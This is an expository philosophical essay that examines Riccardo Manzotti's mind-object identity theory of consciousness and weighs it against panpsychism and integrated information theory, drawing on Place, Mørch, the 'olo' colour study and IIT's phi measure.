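# Riccardo Manzotti's spread mind against panpsychism and integrated information theory

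## Manzotti's claim that experience is the object experienced

According to Riccardo Manzotti's theory of consciousness, which he calls mind-object identity or the spread mind, a person's experience of an object is that very object, as it exists relative to the person's body. Manzotti is a professor of theoretical philosophy at IULM University in Milan and has a doctorate in robotics. On his website, *Mind-Object Identity*, he traces the theory to his failure to design a machine that could see. He presents it as a strictly physicalist theory, in which only physical things exist, and sets it against two better-known proposals, panpsychism and integrated information theory. According to panpsychism, consciousness, or some simple form of it, is a basic feature of all or most matter. According to integrated information theory, an experience is identical with the cause-effect structure of a highly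 integrated physical system, such as part of a brain.

The spread mind, panpsychism and integrated information theory all try to solve the same problem. Physicists describe the world by mass, charge, position and motion, and that description doesn't seem to cover how red looks or how a rose smells. Since Galileo, the usual response has been to place colours and smells in the perceiver's mind and leave only the physical quantities in the world outside. This still leaves unexplained why brain activity should come with any felt quality at all, which philosophers now call the hard problem of consciousness.

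Philosophers developed the mind-brain identity theory in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place argued that consciousness might be a process in the brain, much as lightning is a motion of electric charges. "Lightning" and "electric charge" differ in meaning, and people knew of lightning long before they knew of charges, but lightning and the motion of charges are a single event. J. J. C. Smart started from Place's arguments in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), and David Armstrong built a general materialist theory of mind on similar lines in 1968. Many neuroscientists still accept the identity theory's core, internalism, which is the view that experience sits in the brain or depends entirely on what happens there.

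### The argument by elimination

Manzotti thinks these philosophers had the right kind of theory but identified experience with the wrong physical thing. In *Experiences are Objects* (2016) he separates their position into two claims, that consciousness is physical and that it is inside the body, and points out that the first does not imply the second. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim wrote as if any physicalist must take felt qualities to depend on a person's internal state. Manzotti calls that a non sequitur, and on this point he is surely right, since a tree is physical and is outside the body.

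Manzotti (2019), in *Mind-Object Identity*, then runs the argument on a woman called Jacqueline who is looking at an apple. In outline:

1. Her experience is physical, so it is identical with some physical thing.
2. That thing must have the properties she finds in her experience.
3. She finds something red, round and shiny.
4. Nothing in her brain is red, round or shiny.
5. The apple is all of these, and it is right there in front of her.

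Manzotti claims that a person's experience of an apple is the apple itself. He calls something physical if it has a place in space and time, has effects, and consists of matter or energy, so an apple is as physical as a neuron.

In the second step, Manzotti rules out the brain and identifies the experience with the apple. To rule out the brain, he needs only the uncontroversial half of a principle that goes back to Leibniz: if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B, so a single difference shows that they are two things. To identify the experience with the apple, he needs the other half, that things with the same properties are identical. Manzotti (2021), in *The boundaries and location of consciousness as identity theories deem fit*, states this second half as a premise and says that he adopts it without defending it. Manzotti (2024), in *The Things That Are Me*, is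 more cautious and treats shared properties as necessary but not sufficient for identity. On the cautious version, he can identify the experience with the apple only if every other candidate has been ruled out.

Erik Myin and Farid Zahnoun identify experience with the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. In 2021 Manzotti rejected their view for the same reason he rejects the brain theorists' view, because an activity is not red either. His argument therefore depends on the premise that the experience of a red thing must be a red thing.

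### Place's reply

Place had rejected that idea in 1956, in the founding paper of the theory Manzotti wants to correct. He was answering the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who could not see how electrical disturbances in the cortex could be the seeing of a bright sun in a domed sky. Place attributed this difficulty to the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who describes how things look to her is listing the literal properties of objects on a cinema screen inside her. On his account, someone who reports a green after-image is saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light. Nothing in front of her or in her brain is green, and it would be wrong to posit a non-physical object that is. A brain process can be an experience of that sort without being green. Smart likewise identified the brain process with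 the having of the after-image, and did not count the after-image itself among the things that exist.

If Place is right, step 2 fails and the brain is back in the running.

Manzotti's reply borrows partly from Place. Both deny that there is an inner screen, and both think that colour words apply primarily to things like apples and lamps, which people refer to when they describe their experiences. Manzotti adds that nobody has ever seen a mental red next to a physical red and compared the two. Asked to point to her experience of the apple, Jacqueline could only point to the apple. He therefore sees no reason to suppose that there is a second item, the experience, which lacks the colour.

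An internalist will answer that the second item is a brain state that is *about* the apple, and that a thing can be about something red without being red itself, as the word "red" can. Manzotti replies that philosophers invented this aboutness, which they call intentionality, and that no one has found it either among physical things or in experience. His objection has some force against physicalists who rely on aboutness but cannot say what it consists of. It does not affect Place's view, because his formula refers only to the usual cause of a certain kind of brain process, and causes are physical.

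Place also had a different test for identity, which was whether one description explains the observations that people report under the other. Scientists accept on this basis that lightning is moving charges and that a cloud is droplets, even though lightning does not look like moving charges and a cloud seen from a field does not look like the droplets a climber meets inside it. Manzotti himself cites heat as a model, since temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. Molecules do not feel warm, but they share a pattern of effects with temperature, such as boiling, freezing and the expansion of gases. If a shared pattern of effects is enough to establish that identity, a brain theorist may argue on the same grounds that experience is a brain process, because brain processes also make people say "red" and reach for the apple.

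Place does not explain why a brain process should feel like anything. Closer To Truth's *Place's Empirical Identity and the Phenomenological Fallacy*, a reference entry on his theory, lists this as the theory's main unresolved problem. Manzotti's view, if it works, avoids the problem because it leaves no extra feel to explain. That makes his view attractive, but his case then rests on comparing two theories that each have difficulties, and it does not rule out that experience is a brain process.

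### Relative objects

The obvious objection to calling the experience an apple is that one apple looks different to different people. The apple also has a mass, a hidden side and a faint infrared glow, none of which Jacqueline sees. Manzotti responds by changing the notion of an object.

Manzotti proposes that every property we encounter is relative, as velocity is. A car has no velocity on its own. It moves at 50 miles an hour relative to the road, at zero relative to its driver, and much faster relative to the sun. None of these velocities is more real than the others, and none is in anybody's mind. People say "50 miles an hour" without mentioning the road because the road is always there. A relative object is a bundle of properties that a thing has in relation to another physical thing, which for the objects of our experience is a human body. The same room can be warm relative to one body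 and cool relative to another without contradiction. Jacqueline's experience is the apple made up of the properties it has relative to her. The infrared glow has no effect on her body, so it is not part of that apple.

Colour is his main case. After a viewer stares at a saturated red patch for thirty seconds, a grey or white surface looks blue-green. The textbook explanation is that the eye's red-sensitive receptors have adapted and respond weakly. Manzotti denies that the blue-green is an illusion, though most people would call it one. He holds that the same surface can be white relative to a rested eye and cyan relative to a tired one, and that the rested eye is only the customary reference frame, like the road. He can apply this account to Place's after-image too, at least when the viewer is looking at a surface. If her eyes are shut, he would presumably have to treat it as he treats dreams.

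Some arithmetic helps to show what is relative to what. The eye has three kinds of cone cell, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. One can describe a colour by each kind's share of the total response:

$$(l, m, s) = \frac{(L, M, S)}{L + M + S}$$

As an illustration, if a white canvas drives all three kinds of cone equally, each contributes one third of the total response. If staring at red halves the L response, the responses become 0.5, 1 and 1, and the shares become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a shift towards blue-green. The light leaving the canvas is the same as before, but a physical relation between the canvas and the eye has changed.

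The comparison with velocity holds up so far, but it is less clear that it supports the argument. Anyone can calculate a relative velocity from two other velocities without asking how the motion looks. One can also calculate the cone shares, but the triplet 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 looks no more blue-green than a firing neuron does. Manzotti would reply that one should inspect the canvas, not the number, and do so with a tired eye. The canvas is then plainly cyan. But in that case the only way to find out the relative object's colour is to have the experience, so the match between object and experience, which step 5 presents as a discovery, holds by construction. The two may still be one thing, but their resemblance is not independent evidence that they are.

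### What the body does

Manzotti compares the brain's role in experience to that of a dam. When someone dams a river, a lake forms, and if the dam bursts, the lake disappears. The lake depends on the dam but is not inside it or made of it. In the same way, the body supplies the conditions under which certain properties of the surrounding world can have effects, and so exist as that person's objects. Those objects are the experience, and Manzotti insists that the body does not feel anything.

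This lets him accept nearly everything neuroscientists have learned about how experience depends on the brain. In hemineglect, for example, damage to one hemisphere leaves patients behaving as if half of their surroundings had vanished. Internalists think the damage has destroyed the part of the brain that produces half of the patients' experience, whereas Manzotti thinks it has destroyed the conditions under which half of their world could exist relative to them. The effects of lesions therefore cannot show which view is right, and presumably the effects of anaesthetics cannot either.

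The account has odd consequences about time. Manzotti says that a ruby on an uninhabited planet many light years away has no colour until a person on Earth points a telescope at it. Once that happens, the ruby is red on its own planet at the moment the light left it, which may be before the observer was born. He denies that anything travels backwards in time, since the colour stays undefined until the process that began at the ruby has ended in an eye. Still, whether the ruby was red then depends on what somebody does with a telescope now. The analogy with velocity does little to make this more plausible, because velocity doesn't depend on a signal arriving anywhere.

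### Dreams and hallucinations

People also experience things that are not there. Macbeth sees a dagger where there is none, so it seems his experience cannot be a dagger. Most philosophers who think we perceive the world directly treat hallucination as a different kind of state from perception. Manzotti makes the stronger claim that the dagger exists, but in another place and at another time.

Manzotti extends the claim to dreams in two steps. First, he expands the present to include past objects that still affect the brain. Light takes about a second to reach an eye from the moon and eight minutes from the sun, and a star may have burned out before anyone sees it. Perception always reaches into the past, and the delay has no natural limit, so a sleeper's brain can still be responding tonight to an apple eaten yesterday. Second, he argues that objects from different times can combine in a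 dream. In his example, a man sees a pink building one day, an elephant at the zoo the next and a bird the week after. A year later, while sleep shuts out the bedroom, the three produce a joint effect in his brain and he dreams of a pink flying elephant. For Manzotti, the dream is an object whose parts are scattered over space and time. He compares it to a face, whose eyes, nose and mouth count as one thing because they act together on a viewer.

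The comparison with starlight is weaker than it first appears. A beam carries the star's pattern to the eye, but during the year between the zoo visit and the dream, the only trace of the elephant is a change in the dreamer's brain. The brain also determines which traces are combined. The pinkness raises a further problem. The dreamer finds an elephant that is pink all over, while the scattered object has its pink on a building and its elephant shape at the zoo. By the test Manzotti applied to neurons, the thing that is the experience should have its properties in the arrangement the dreamer finds. A face meets this test because its parts are arranged as the perceiver finds them, but the scattered elephant does not.

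### The falsifier, and people blind from birth

Manzotti's theory of dreams can be tested. If every dream reshuffles things the dreamer has met, no dream should contain a new basic ingredient. In 2019 Manzotti wrote that his model would fail if anyone hallucinated such an ingredient. In SelfAwarePatterns' 2023 *Q&A on the Mind Object Identity hypothesis*, he said it would be enough to refute the model to produce a person blind from birth who dreams in colour, a colour in virtual reality "that does not exist", or someone who can imagine a hue between blue and yellow that is not green. On his model, stimulating the brain, with drugs or by other means, should never produce an experience of something the person has not met.

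Manzotti's chief evidence comes from people blind from birth. In the studies he cites, they report dreaming of the shapes and textures they know by touch, but not of colours. When researchers magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of blind Braille readers, they felt sensations in their fingers. Manzotti also cites the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose patients relived moments from their own past, and nothing new, when he stimulated their brains during surgery. One well-known apparent exception is a Turkish painter, born blind, who claimed to see colours in his mind, but Manzotti considers that story debunked.

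These findings fit Manzotti's theory, but they fit internalism about as well. A cortex that has never received signals from working eyes does not develop into an ordinary visual cortex. One of the blog's readers made this objection, arguing that vision involves learning and that people blind from birth often have damage somewhere along the visual pathway. An internalist can accept that brains might produce new basic qualities without predicting that untrained brains will. The absence of such cases therefore counts only a little in Manzotti's favour, though a single clear case of a new quality would count heavily against him.

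### The "olo" experiment

In April 2025, Fong, Doyle and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley and the University of Washington, published what looks like a clear case in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*. The M cone's range of sensitivity lies between those of the L and S cones and overlaps with them, so any natural light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones. No one outside a laboratory has ever had a signal from M cones alone, which would be (0, 1, 0) in the notation above. The team tried to produce this signal by aiming light at single cells.

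They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each subject's retina and sorted them by type. Then they tracked the retina with nearly invisible infrared light, to correct for the eye's constant small movements, and fired about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second at chosen cells. The subject saw a small square, 0.9 degrees across and slightly to one side of the point she was looking at. When the team aimed only at M cones, subjects saw a blue-green more saturated than any they knew, which the team named "olo".

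Five subjects made 222 colour matches in all, adjusting a second light until it looked the same as the square. Every subject had to add white to olo to match it to the purest teal that a single wavelength can give, which places olo outside the range of colours that natural light can produce. They rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the teals. As a control, the researchers sometimes shifted each dose of light two cones away from its target, and the square returned to the ordinary colour of the laser. The team estimated that only a third of the light the cones captured reached the intended cells, so the colour people saw was only partway to pure olo.

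This result comes very close to refuting what Manzotti wrote in 2023. A machine showed people a colour, olo, that they had never seen and that no ordinary object could have shown them. He can hardly dismiss olo as a stronger teal, because he also denies that the brain can fill in Hume's missing shade of blue, and if a shade between two familiar ones would count as new, olo does too.

But in 2019 Manzotti had already given a reply he could use here. Experiments that seem to extend experience, he wrote, have always needed "prostheses or other contraptions", and these may let a body pick out new *external* properties. One of the two studies he cites there is Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida's 1983 study of reddish green and yellowish blue, and yellowish blue sounds a lot like the hue he would later name as a refutation. He can give the same reply about olo. The laser light is outside the brain,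 and how it falls on the different cones is a relation between a physical thing and a body. Relative to that retina, he can say, the light *is* olo. The control condition even fits his view, since the same light in a different alignment has a different colour. Fong and colleagues also mention that earlier researchers had favoured the M cones by bleaching the L cones with red light and then showing green. This is like Manzotti's example of the tired eye, and someone who accepts that the canvas in that example is really cyan has little reason to deny that the laser light is really olo.

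This way out creates a problem for Manzotti, however. An infrared camera reveals heat that was already there. The Berkeley apparatus uses a map of the subject's own cells to work out how to stimulate them, and it reveals no hidden feature of laser light. If that counts as meeting a new external property, it is hard to see why an electric current should not count as well. Manzotti has wavered on this point. Readers of the blog asked him what would happen if someone electrically triggered the red receptors of Mary, an imaginary scientist who has never seen colour. He first answered that there was no reason why anything should happen, and later that she would see a colour because she "would be a color", a relative property in the external world. On the second answer, any device that produces a new experience has thereby supplied the object, so no experiment with a device could count against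 his theory.

To keep the claim testable, Manzotti would have to distinguish between kinds of stimulation, most naturally between what reaches the sense organs and what acts directly on the brain. Olo would then not count against the claim, and his prediction about drugs and brain stimulation would still stand. Dreams are a poor test of that prediction, since a sleeper has no second light to adjust and can only report from memory. A better test would be to stimulate the visual cortex of a sighted volunteer with an electrode and ask her to match the colour she sees using an adjustable lamp. If she had to add white to the electrode's colour before any lamp could match it, Manzotti would have to give up either the prediction or the distinction.

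## Why Manzotti rejects panpsychism, and whether he escapes it

Manzotti places experience outside the head, among objects such as apples and stars. Readers often conclude that he must think these objects are conscious, which would make him a panpsychist. He rejects the label on the first page of his 2019 paper and has continued to reject it since, sometimes heatedly. Whether he is right to reject it depends on what panpsychists hold, and their best case is more careful than the claim that stones have thoughts.

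### The case for panpsychism

Hedda Hassel Mørch sets out the panpsychist case in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023). Physicists describe matter by what it does. To have mass is to resist acceleration and attract other masses, and to have charge is to attract opposite charges and repel like ones. Even taking up space, which Descartes thought was the essence of matter, amounts to keeping other things out, as Leibniz pointed out. These are all relations. Panpsychists argue that relations need something to hold between, much as a program needs hardware to run on, so matter must also have an intrinsic nature, a way it is in itself. Experience is the only candidate we know of, because we know what pain or the look of red is like in itself, beyond its causes and effects. Since one shouldn't posit an unknown property where a known one would do, panpsychists conclude that experience,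 in some extremely simple form, is the intrinsic nature of all matter.

Philosophers call this Russellian panpsychism, after Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1927 that physics describes only structure. Galen Strawson and Philip Goff are among its best-known defenders. Strawson also argues that experience could not have arisen from matter that wholly lacked it, because that would be "unintelligible even to God".

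Panpsychism appeals to philosophers who find both physicalism and dualism unworkable. Physicalists still face the hard problem. Dualists, who treat experience as separate from matter, cannot give it a causal role, because physical events seem to have sufficient physical causes already. Russellian panpsychists hold that experience is what those physical causes are in themselves, so it has a causal role without interfering in physics.

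Most panpsychists do not think that furniture is conscious. In *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, Mørch (2018) lists three ways in which a thing can be associated with consciousness: it may be conscious as a whole, consist of conscious parts, or belong to a larger conscious whole. For most panpsychists, a person is conscious as a whole, while a table only consists of conscious particles.

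Panpsychists must then explain how many simple experiences become one complex experience like ours, which they call the combination problem. In William James's classic illustration from 1890, twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they are packed together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. If a person's experience is nothing more than many tiny ones suitably arranged, one can still imagine the arrangement without the person's experience, which is the same problem physicalists face. If the tiny experiences instead *cause* an additional, larger one, panpsychists face the dualist's problem that the larger experience has no effects left to produce, because the tiny ones already underlie every particle in the brain.

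Goff has proposed that some physical relation is, in its own nature, the relation of being experienced together. The most likely candidate is the spatial relation, but everything in space is spatially related, so half a rock and some of the air around it would share a mind. Mørch has helped to develop another proposal, that small experiences fuse like drops of water and stop existing separately. But there is no sign that the particles in a brain do this.

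### Could God delete experience?

Manzotti's main objection is that panpsychism only moves the mystery of consciousness elsewhere. In *There is no problem of consciousness* (2023) he puts it among the "ad hoc hypotheses" that do this, and he explained why in his exchange with the readers of SelfAwarePatterns. Dualists attach non-physical mental properties to human brains. Panpsychists, as he sees it, keep those properties and attach them to everything, so their view is "dualism on steroids". He then asked what would happen if God deleted every mental property. If panpsychists were right, he said, everything would carry on as usual but without experience. If mind-object identity is right, God could not do this, because there are only physical properties to delete.

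The test relies on a criterion of existence that Manzotti adopted in 2021 as a working premise. Something exists only if it has a place in space and time and has effects that nothing else accounts for. A mental property does not meet this criterion if it merely accompanies a physical property that accounts for all the effects.

One of the blog's readers objected that this misdescribes panpsychism. If the physical world is at least partly the manifestation of mental properties, deleting those properties would delete the world. Mørch makes the point more exactly by distinguishing two principles. The narrow one is that every physical effect has a cause with *only* physical properties, which would leave experience with no causal role. The broad one is that the causal *structure* behind every physical effect is physical, which leaves open what has that structure. She argues that the scientific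 evidence supports only the broad principle, so experience can have a causal role by being what has that structure.

Manzotti replied that mental properties can have no causal role if they differ from physical ones, and that they would be physical if they had one. This is a weak reply, because it settles the dispute by definition. If an electron's experience is what the electron is in itself, it would seem to count as physical by Manzotti's own definition. Strawson would accept that, since he regards himself as a physicalist. Manzotti's test works against someone who adds mental properties to a physical world already complete without them, but not against Strawson, Goff or Mørch.

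A changed version of the test would give them more trouble. Suppose God left every particle with some feeling but exchanged one feeling for another, keeping all the relations the same. Physicists would notice nothing. Perhaps the structure needs some feeling to exist, but it would not matter which, and the painfulness of a burn would not be why anyone pulls her hand away. Manzotti does not argue this way, but he could, since he quotes with approval Sydney Shoemaker's principle that two properties which always contribute the same causal powers are one property. Mørch could reply with an idea she has defended, that we know causal power itself from the inside, in acting and in having a motive to act. If so, a feeling's quality presumably cannot be separated from its power, and God could not make the exchange. But this reply requires the reader to accept much more than the original argument did,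 because it is far from obvious that the pull between two charges is anything like a motive.

### Filling the gap in physics

Manzotti might also deny that there is a gap for experience to fill. Some philosophers hold that relations need no intrinsic natures behind them, and Mørch concedes that if this is right, experience starts to look redundant again. The physicist Carlo Rovelli comes close to this position in *Relations and Panpsychism* (2021), where he argues that twentieth-century physics revealed a pervasive relational side to the world. He thinks this partly vindicates panpsychists, because something like having a perspective is universal, but undermines the motives for panpsychism proper. When a reader of the blog suggested that mind-object identity was an extended version of Rovelli's physics, Manzotti accepted only a few analogies. Manzotti said his own theory has a single building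 block, the relative object, and does not contain relations as further items.

In his most recent statement he grants the panpsychists' complaint. Manzotti (2026), in *Oltre il processo. Verso un Esistenzialismo Critico*, points to the laws for the electrical force between two charges and the gravitational force between two masses:

$$F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

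Coulomb's law and Newton's law of gravitation have the same form, so someone who knew only the form could not tell what makes a charge different from a mass. Manzotti writes that such equations give a skeleton without flesh. Alfred North Whitehead, whose process philosophy is a model for some panpsychists, filled this gap by treating the basic events of nature as moments of experience. Manzotti thinks nothing needs to be added, because what we find in the world is force, pressure and extension themselves, never the abstract form.

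A panpsychist may well reply that by "experience" she just means pressure as we encounter it, rather than pressure as an equation describes it. She and Manzotti agree that the equations leave something out, and they would look for it in much the same place, but they still disagree about whether it is in any way mental.

### One red

Manzotti won't call it mental because he denies that there are phenomenal properties. On his view, the only red is the apple's, and there is no felt red beside it. In 2019 he explained how he thinks people came to believe in a second, felt red. They picked out one class of relative properties as the objective ones and demoted the rest to appearances. They then compared red apples with grey brains, found no red in the brain, and concluded that the mental differs from the physical. But the comparison shows only that apples differ from brains. This is a good diagnosis,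 and it applies to a lot of casual writing about the hard problem.

However, this does not fully establish that there is only one red. Mørch draws the usual distinction between physical redness, an apple's disposition to reflect some wavelengths and absorb others, which remains when nobody is looking, and phenomenal redness, which also occurs in dreams. Manzotti's red fits the second description better. It needs a perceiver's body, as the ruby on the distant planet showed, it changes when her eyes are tired, and he allows that it occurs in her dreams. A critic could say that he has kept phenomenal red but located it in the apple and called it physical. Manzotti would again compare red to velocity, but nobody had supposed that velocity was an experience.

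Manzotti identifies Jacqueline's experience with the apple but resists the conclusion that the apple is an experience. He says the identity runs only one way, from experience to the physical world, and compares Smart, who proposed that sensations are brain processes without implying that brain processes are sensations. Taken literally, this cannot be right, since identity has no direction. Manzotti himself had written in *Experiences are Objects* that when an identity holds, "A is B, and viceversa". Smart's example supports the narrower claim that every sensation may be a brain process even though many brain processes are not sensations. Similarly, every experience might be a relative object even if some relative objects are not experiences. Manzotti has a stronger case when he denies that the apple *has* an experience, an idea he calls "crazy and question begging". Jacqueline's experience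 can be an apple without the apple perceiving anything, just as a melody can be what someone hears without hearing anything itself.

He goes further and says that nothing experiences, feels or sees, not even eyes or brains. On the blog he wrote, "There is no consciousness, just existence." Yet he subtitled the 2019 paper *A Solution to the Hard Problem*, and in 2021 he assumed that consciousness is real. One can reconcile these statements by separating two things people mean by consciousness, the qualities a person experiences and her experiencing of them. Manzotti keeps the qualities and explains them as located in objects, as scientists kept heat when they explained it. He eliminates the experiencing, as chemists eliminated phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things.

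Manzotti's view looks similar to panqualityism, a relative of panpsychism. Panqualityists such as Sam Coleman hold that matter has qualities, like colours, that exist without anyone experiencing them. Critics ask how combining unexperienced qualities could produce experienced ones. Manzotti can reply that it never does, because on his view there is no experiencing to produce. This gives him an advantage over panqualityists, if one can believe that there is no experiencing.

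The spread mind theory is easier to believe about colours than about pains, because we can point to a coloured thing. When blog readers asked about feelings, Manzotti said that fear is the body trying to avoid something while its heart rate and other functions change in a stereotyped way, and that pains are "bodily objects", identical with what the body does. He rightly called his reply about pains "very unsatisfactory". By the test he applied to neurons, something in a burnt finger would have to hurt in the way an apple is red, and nothing there seems to. It is also hard to understand how there could be a pain that nobody feels.

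### The worm and the table

The reader who objected to the deletion test had first asked whether a worm eating its way through an apple is conscious, since it is related to the apple much as a person who eats or touches it is. Manzotti answered that there is no "magic threshold" at which a system becomes conscious. In his view, every object brings other relative objects into existence. A table brings only weights into existence, so its relative world is "rather dull". A worm's body brings many more properties into existence, and a human body brings still more, including more complex ones. The human world also reaches further back in time, because events from decades ago still affect what a person does, whereas a worm reacts mostly to what has just happened.

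The reader replied that on this account even a table or a rock could have very limited experiences, which sounded like panpsychism. Manzotti said that he had never attributed experiences to the table, and that he did not think the reader's brain had any either. He held that there are only objects, and that what we have called experience is their existence. He suggested the name "panphysicalism" if the view needed a label of that kind.

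The reader then asked why he based his theory on objects, when one could just as well say that the apple and the person are both subjects. Manzotti answered that experience requires an experiencer, whereas matter exists by itself. That answer is odd, because on his theory nothing we encounter has its properties by itself.

Manzotti is familiar with the suspicion that his theory is panpsychism renamed. In 2009 he contributed a chapter titled *Does process externalism support panpsychism?* to a collection on panpsychism. SelfAwarePatterns' *The urge to downplay the brain* argues that because objects stand in relation to one another everywhere, Manzotti can avoid panpsychism only by giving brains, or systems that work like them, a special role, and that his theory would then no longer be just about objects in relation.

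Panpsychists claim that experience is a basic feature which physics leaves out, and that it is widespread. Manzotti plainly rejects the first claim, and Closer to Truth accordingly lists his theory under materialism, but he is nearer to panpsychists on the second than he admits. If the apple's weight relates to the table as the red apple relates to Jacqueline, only duller, then the table itself has whatever we call consciousness in her. Mørch would not go that far, since she allows that the table's particles are conscious but not the table itself. If the two cases differ in kind, something about Jacqueline's body must make the difference, but Manzotti has said there is no threshold.

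Manzotti responds by treating the cases alike and denying that there is any experiencing in either. This is consistent, and it separates him from panpsychists, who insist that there is something it is like to be a particle. But he escapes panpsychism only by eliminating experiencing, and someone who thinks that Jacqueline really does feel and see things will have no reason to limit experience to her.

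### What limits one person's experience

Another reader, Alex, came to accept that the theory is physicalist but still saw a problem. Manzotti allows the parts of a dream to be years and miles apart, provided they jointly affect the dreamer's brain. But nearly everything close enough for light to have reached us has affected that brain in some way. If a person's experience is one object because its parts are causally connected, her experience should include the whole observable universe, which it obviously doesn't.

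Manzotti replied that the boundary is a fact even if nobody has yet stated the rule behind it. He argued that perception and dreams have stable limits (we don't dream of the Big Bang, for example), so presumably a law fixes them, and we should look for it. He complained that researchers have spent decades hoping to see how mental properties emerge from brains, while his critics dismiss a causal law after perhaps a weekend's thought. He said he had partly outlined such a law in *Consciousness and Object* (2017) and would soon set it out properly.

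It is fair to ask for patience, but Alex argued that the kind of law matters. A law stating which physical systems give rise to experience would suit a dualist, who takes experience and the physical system to be two things. Manzotti says they are one, so he has no use for such a law. He needs a law stating which scattered things form a single physical object, and known physics does not seem to contain one that limits the object to what a person is aware of.

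The 2019 paper has the beginnings of a rule. Manzotti writes that when someone looks from one star to another light years away, the two experiences are bound together because they have effects close together in her brain, in space and time. He doesn't say how close the effects must be. Closeness also can't be enough, because blood temperature and blood sugar affect the brain too, and mostly go unnoticed. The rule must also pick out one link in each causal chain, since the lamp, the apple and the light travelling to the eye all contribute to the same effect.

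The blog's host raised a version of this difficulty with Manzotti, observing that an image file opened in a data viewer shows no colours, although the file carries part of what causes people to see them. Why does memory reach back to the original yellow thing when the data viewer doesn't? Manzotti answered that neurons have a different causal structure from the viewer. That may be true, but it means that the organisation of the brain determines which objects belong to a person's experience, which is nearly all an internalist would want him to concede.

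The difficulty resembles the combination problem in reverse. Panpsychists have to explain how some of countless small experiences make up one person's, whereas Manzotti has to explain what marks off one person's share of a single web of interacting objects. Causation joins too much together, as Goff's spatial relation did. Manzotti's task is easier in one respect, because he only has to find a boundary among physical things, not get a large feeling out of small ones. But panpsychists have at least one exact proposal to try, which Mørch suggests they could borrow from integrated information theory. The theory uses Φ to measure how much a system's causal structure depends on its parts being connected. A system is conscious as a whole only if its Φ is higher than that of any of its parts and of any larger system it belongs to.

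## Why Manzotti rejects integrated information theory

Manzotti needs a rule that determines where a person's experience ends, and integrated information theory (IIT) has one. He rejects the theory anyway, because he thinks its supporters never explain why integrated information should feel like anything, and because he thinks information does not exist. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist, has been revising the theory for more than twenty years, and some of Manzotti's criticisms fit the current version poorly.

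### How the theory works

Most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and ask how it produces experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start with experience and ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. They list five features that they think every conceivable experience has:

- It exists for the one who has it.
- It is this particular experience and no other.
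- It is a single whole. Nobody sees the left half of a bedroom in one experience and the right half in another.
- It has definite limits. It takes in the visual field but not what is behind one's head.
- It has structure, such as a hand lying on a book.

They then turn each feature into a requirement on causes and effects. They use "physical" to mean only what someone can establish by manipulating things and observing the results. A conscious system must act on itself as a whole and in a way specific to its current state. It must also have definite limits and act through parts that have their own causes and effects within it.

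To find out whether a system is a whole, the theorists work out what would happen if they cut it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, divide the system's units into parts, replace the signals that cross the division with random noise, and calculate how much less firmly the system now determines its own next state. If the intact system produces that state with probability $p$, and the cut system with probability $p_{\text{cut}}$, the loss is

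$$\varphi = p \,\log_2 \frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}}$$

Suppose that each of two units copies the other with 90 per cent reliability, and both are on. The chance that both will be on at the next step is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If noise replaces the signal from the first unit to the second, the second will be on only half the time, and the chance falls to 0.45. By the theory's measure, the loss is about 0.69. The theorists make the same calculation for the system's previous state and keep the smaller result. They repeat this for every way of cutting the system into parts. The system's score is its loss under the least damaging cut, after an allowance for how many connections each cut severs. If some cut causes no loss, the score is zero.

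Many overlapping groups of units can have positive scores, but only the highest-scoring group counts. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, three units together score 0.13, two of them score 0.17, and one of those two alone scores 0.06. The theorists call the highest-scoring group, here the pair, a complex, and treat the third unit as part of its surroundings. They then work out what each subset of the complex's units causes, what causes it, and how these causes and effects overlap. On their theory, the resulting cause-effect structure is the experience. Capital Φ now stands for the summed scores of everything in that structure and measures how much consciousness there is, although older accounts also use Φ for the score from cutting. A system that scores zero when cut has no Φ in either sense. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a brain, since even four units can have 15 causal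 components and 32,767 relations among them.

Tononi and Boly believe that the main complex in a human brain lies towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense grids. The cerebellum is intricate too, but seems to contribute nothing to experience. IIT's supporters say this is because the cerebellum is organised into separate modules, which can form only very small complexes.

### The missing explanation

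Manzotti and Owcarz (2020), in *The Ontological Impossibility of Digital Consciousness*, complain that in Tononi's theory information turns into experience through "some unexplained special power". Integrated information may give the best description of what goes on in a brain, but they see no reason why it should produce anything like our experience of the world. They say the theory's supporters can only answer that its doing so is a brute fact of nature. They think this answer amounts to assuming either idealism, which puts mind before matter, or panpsychism.

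Tononi and Boly say that people often ask them why a cause-effect structure would "give rise to" experience, and they think the question reverses the order. In their view, experience comes first, and the cause-effect structure is an account of it in terms of what people can observe and manipulate. They deny that experience and the structure are two things that need to be linked.

That is a fair answer to anyone who asks how information *produces* experience, but it doesn't show that whatever meets the five requirements is an experience. Albantakis and colleagues argue that the requirements are sufficient because experience has no further essential features. Even if their list is complete, it describes features such as felt unity, whereas a system that meets the requirements has causal unity. Manzotti asks whether causal unity brings felt unity with it. Tononi and Boly admit that one can deny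 the physical requirements without absurdity, and Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the features of experience to these requirements as an inference to a good explanation. The identity is therefore a hypothesis, to be judged by what it explains.

Integrated information theory explains the experience of space better than the experience of colour. On this theory, seen space feels extended because every spot in it overlaps, touches or contains others, and the causes and effects of a grid of neurons are related in the same ways. Tononi and Boly conjecture that each colour is a small substructure belonging to a tightly linked group of neurons, and they describe this work as ongoing. The theory is therefore least developed on colour, where Manzotti's argument about missing redness is strongest.

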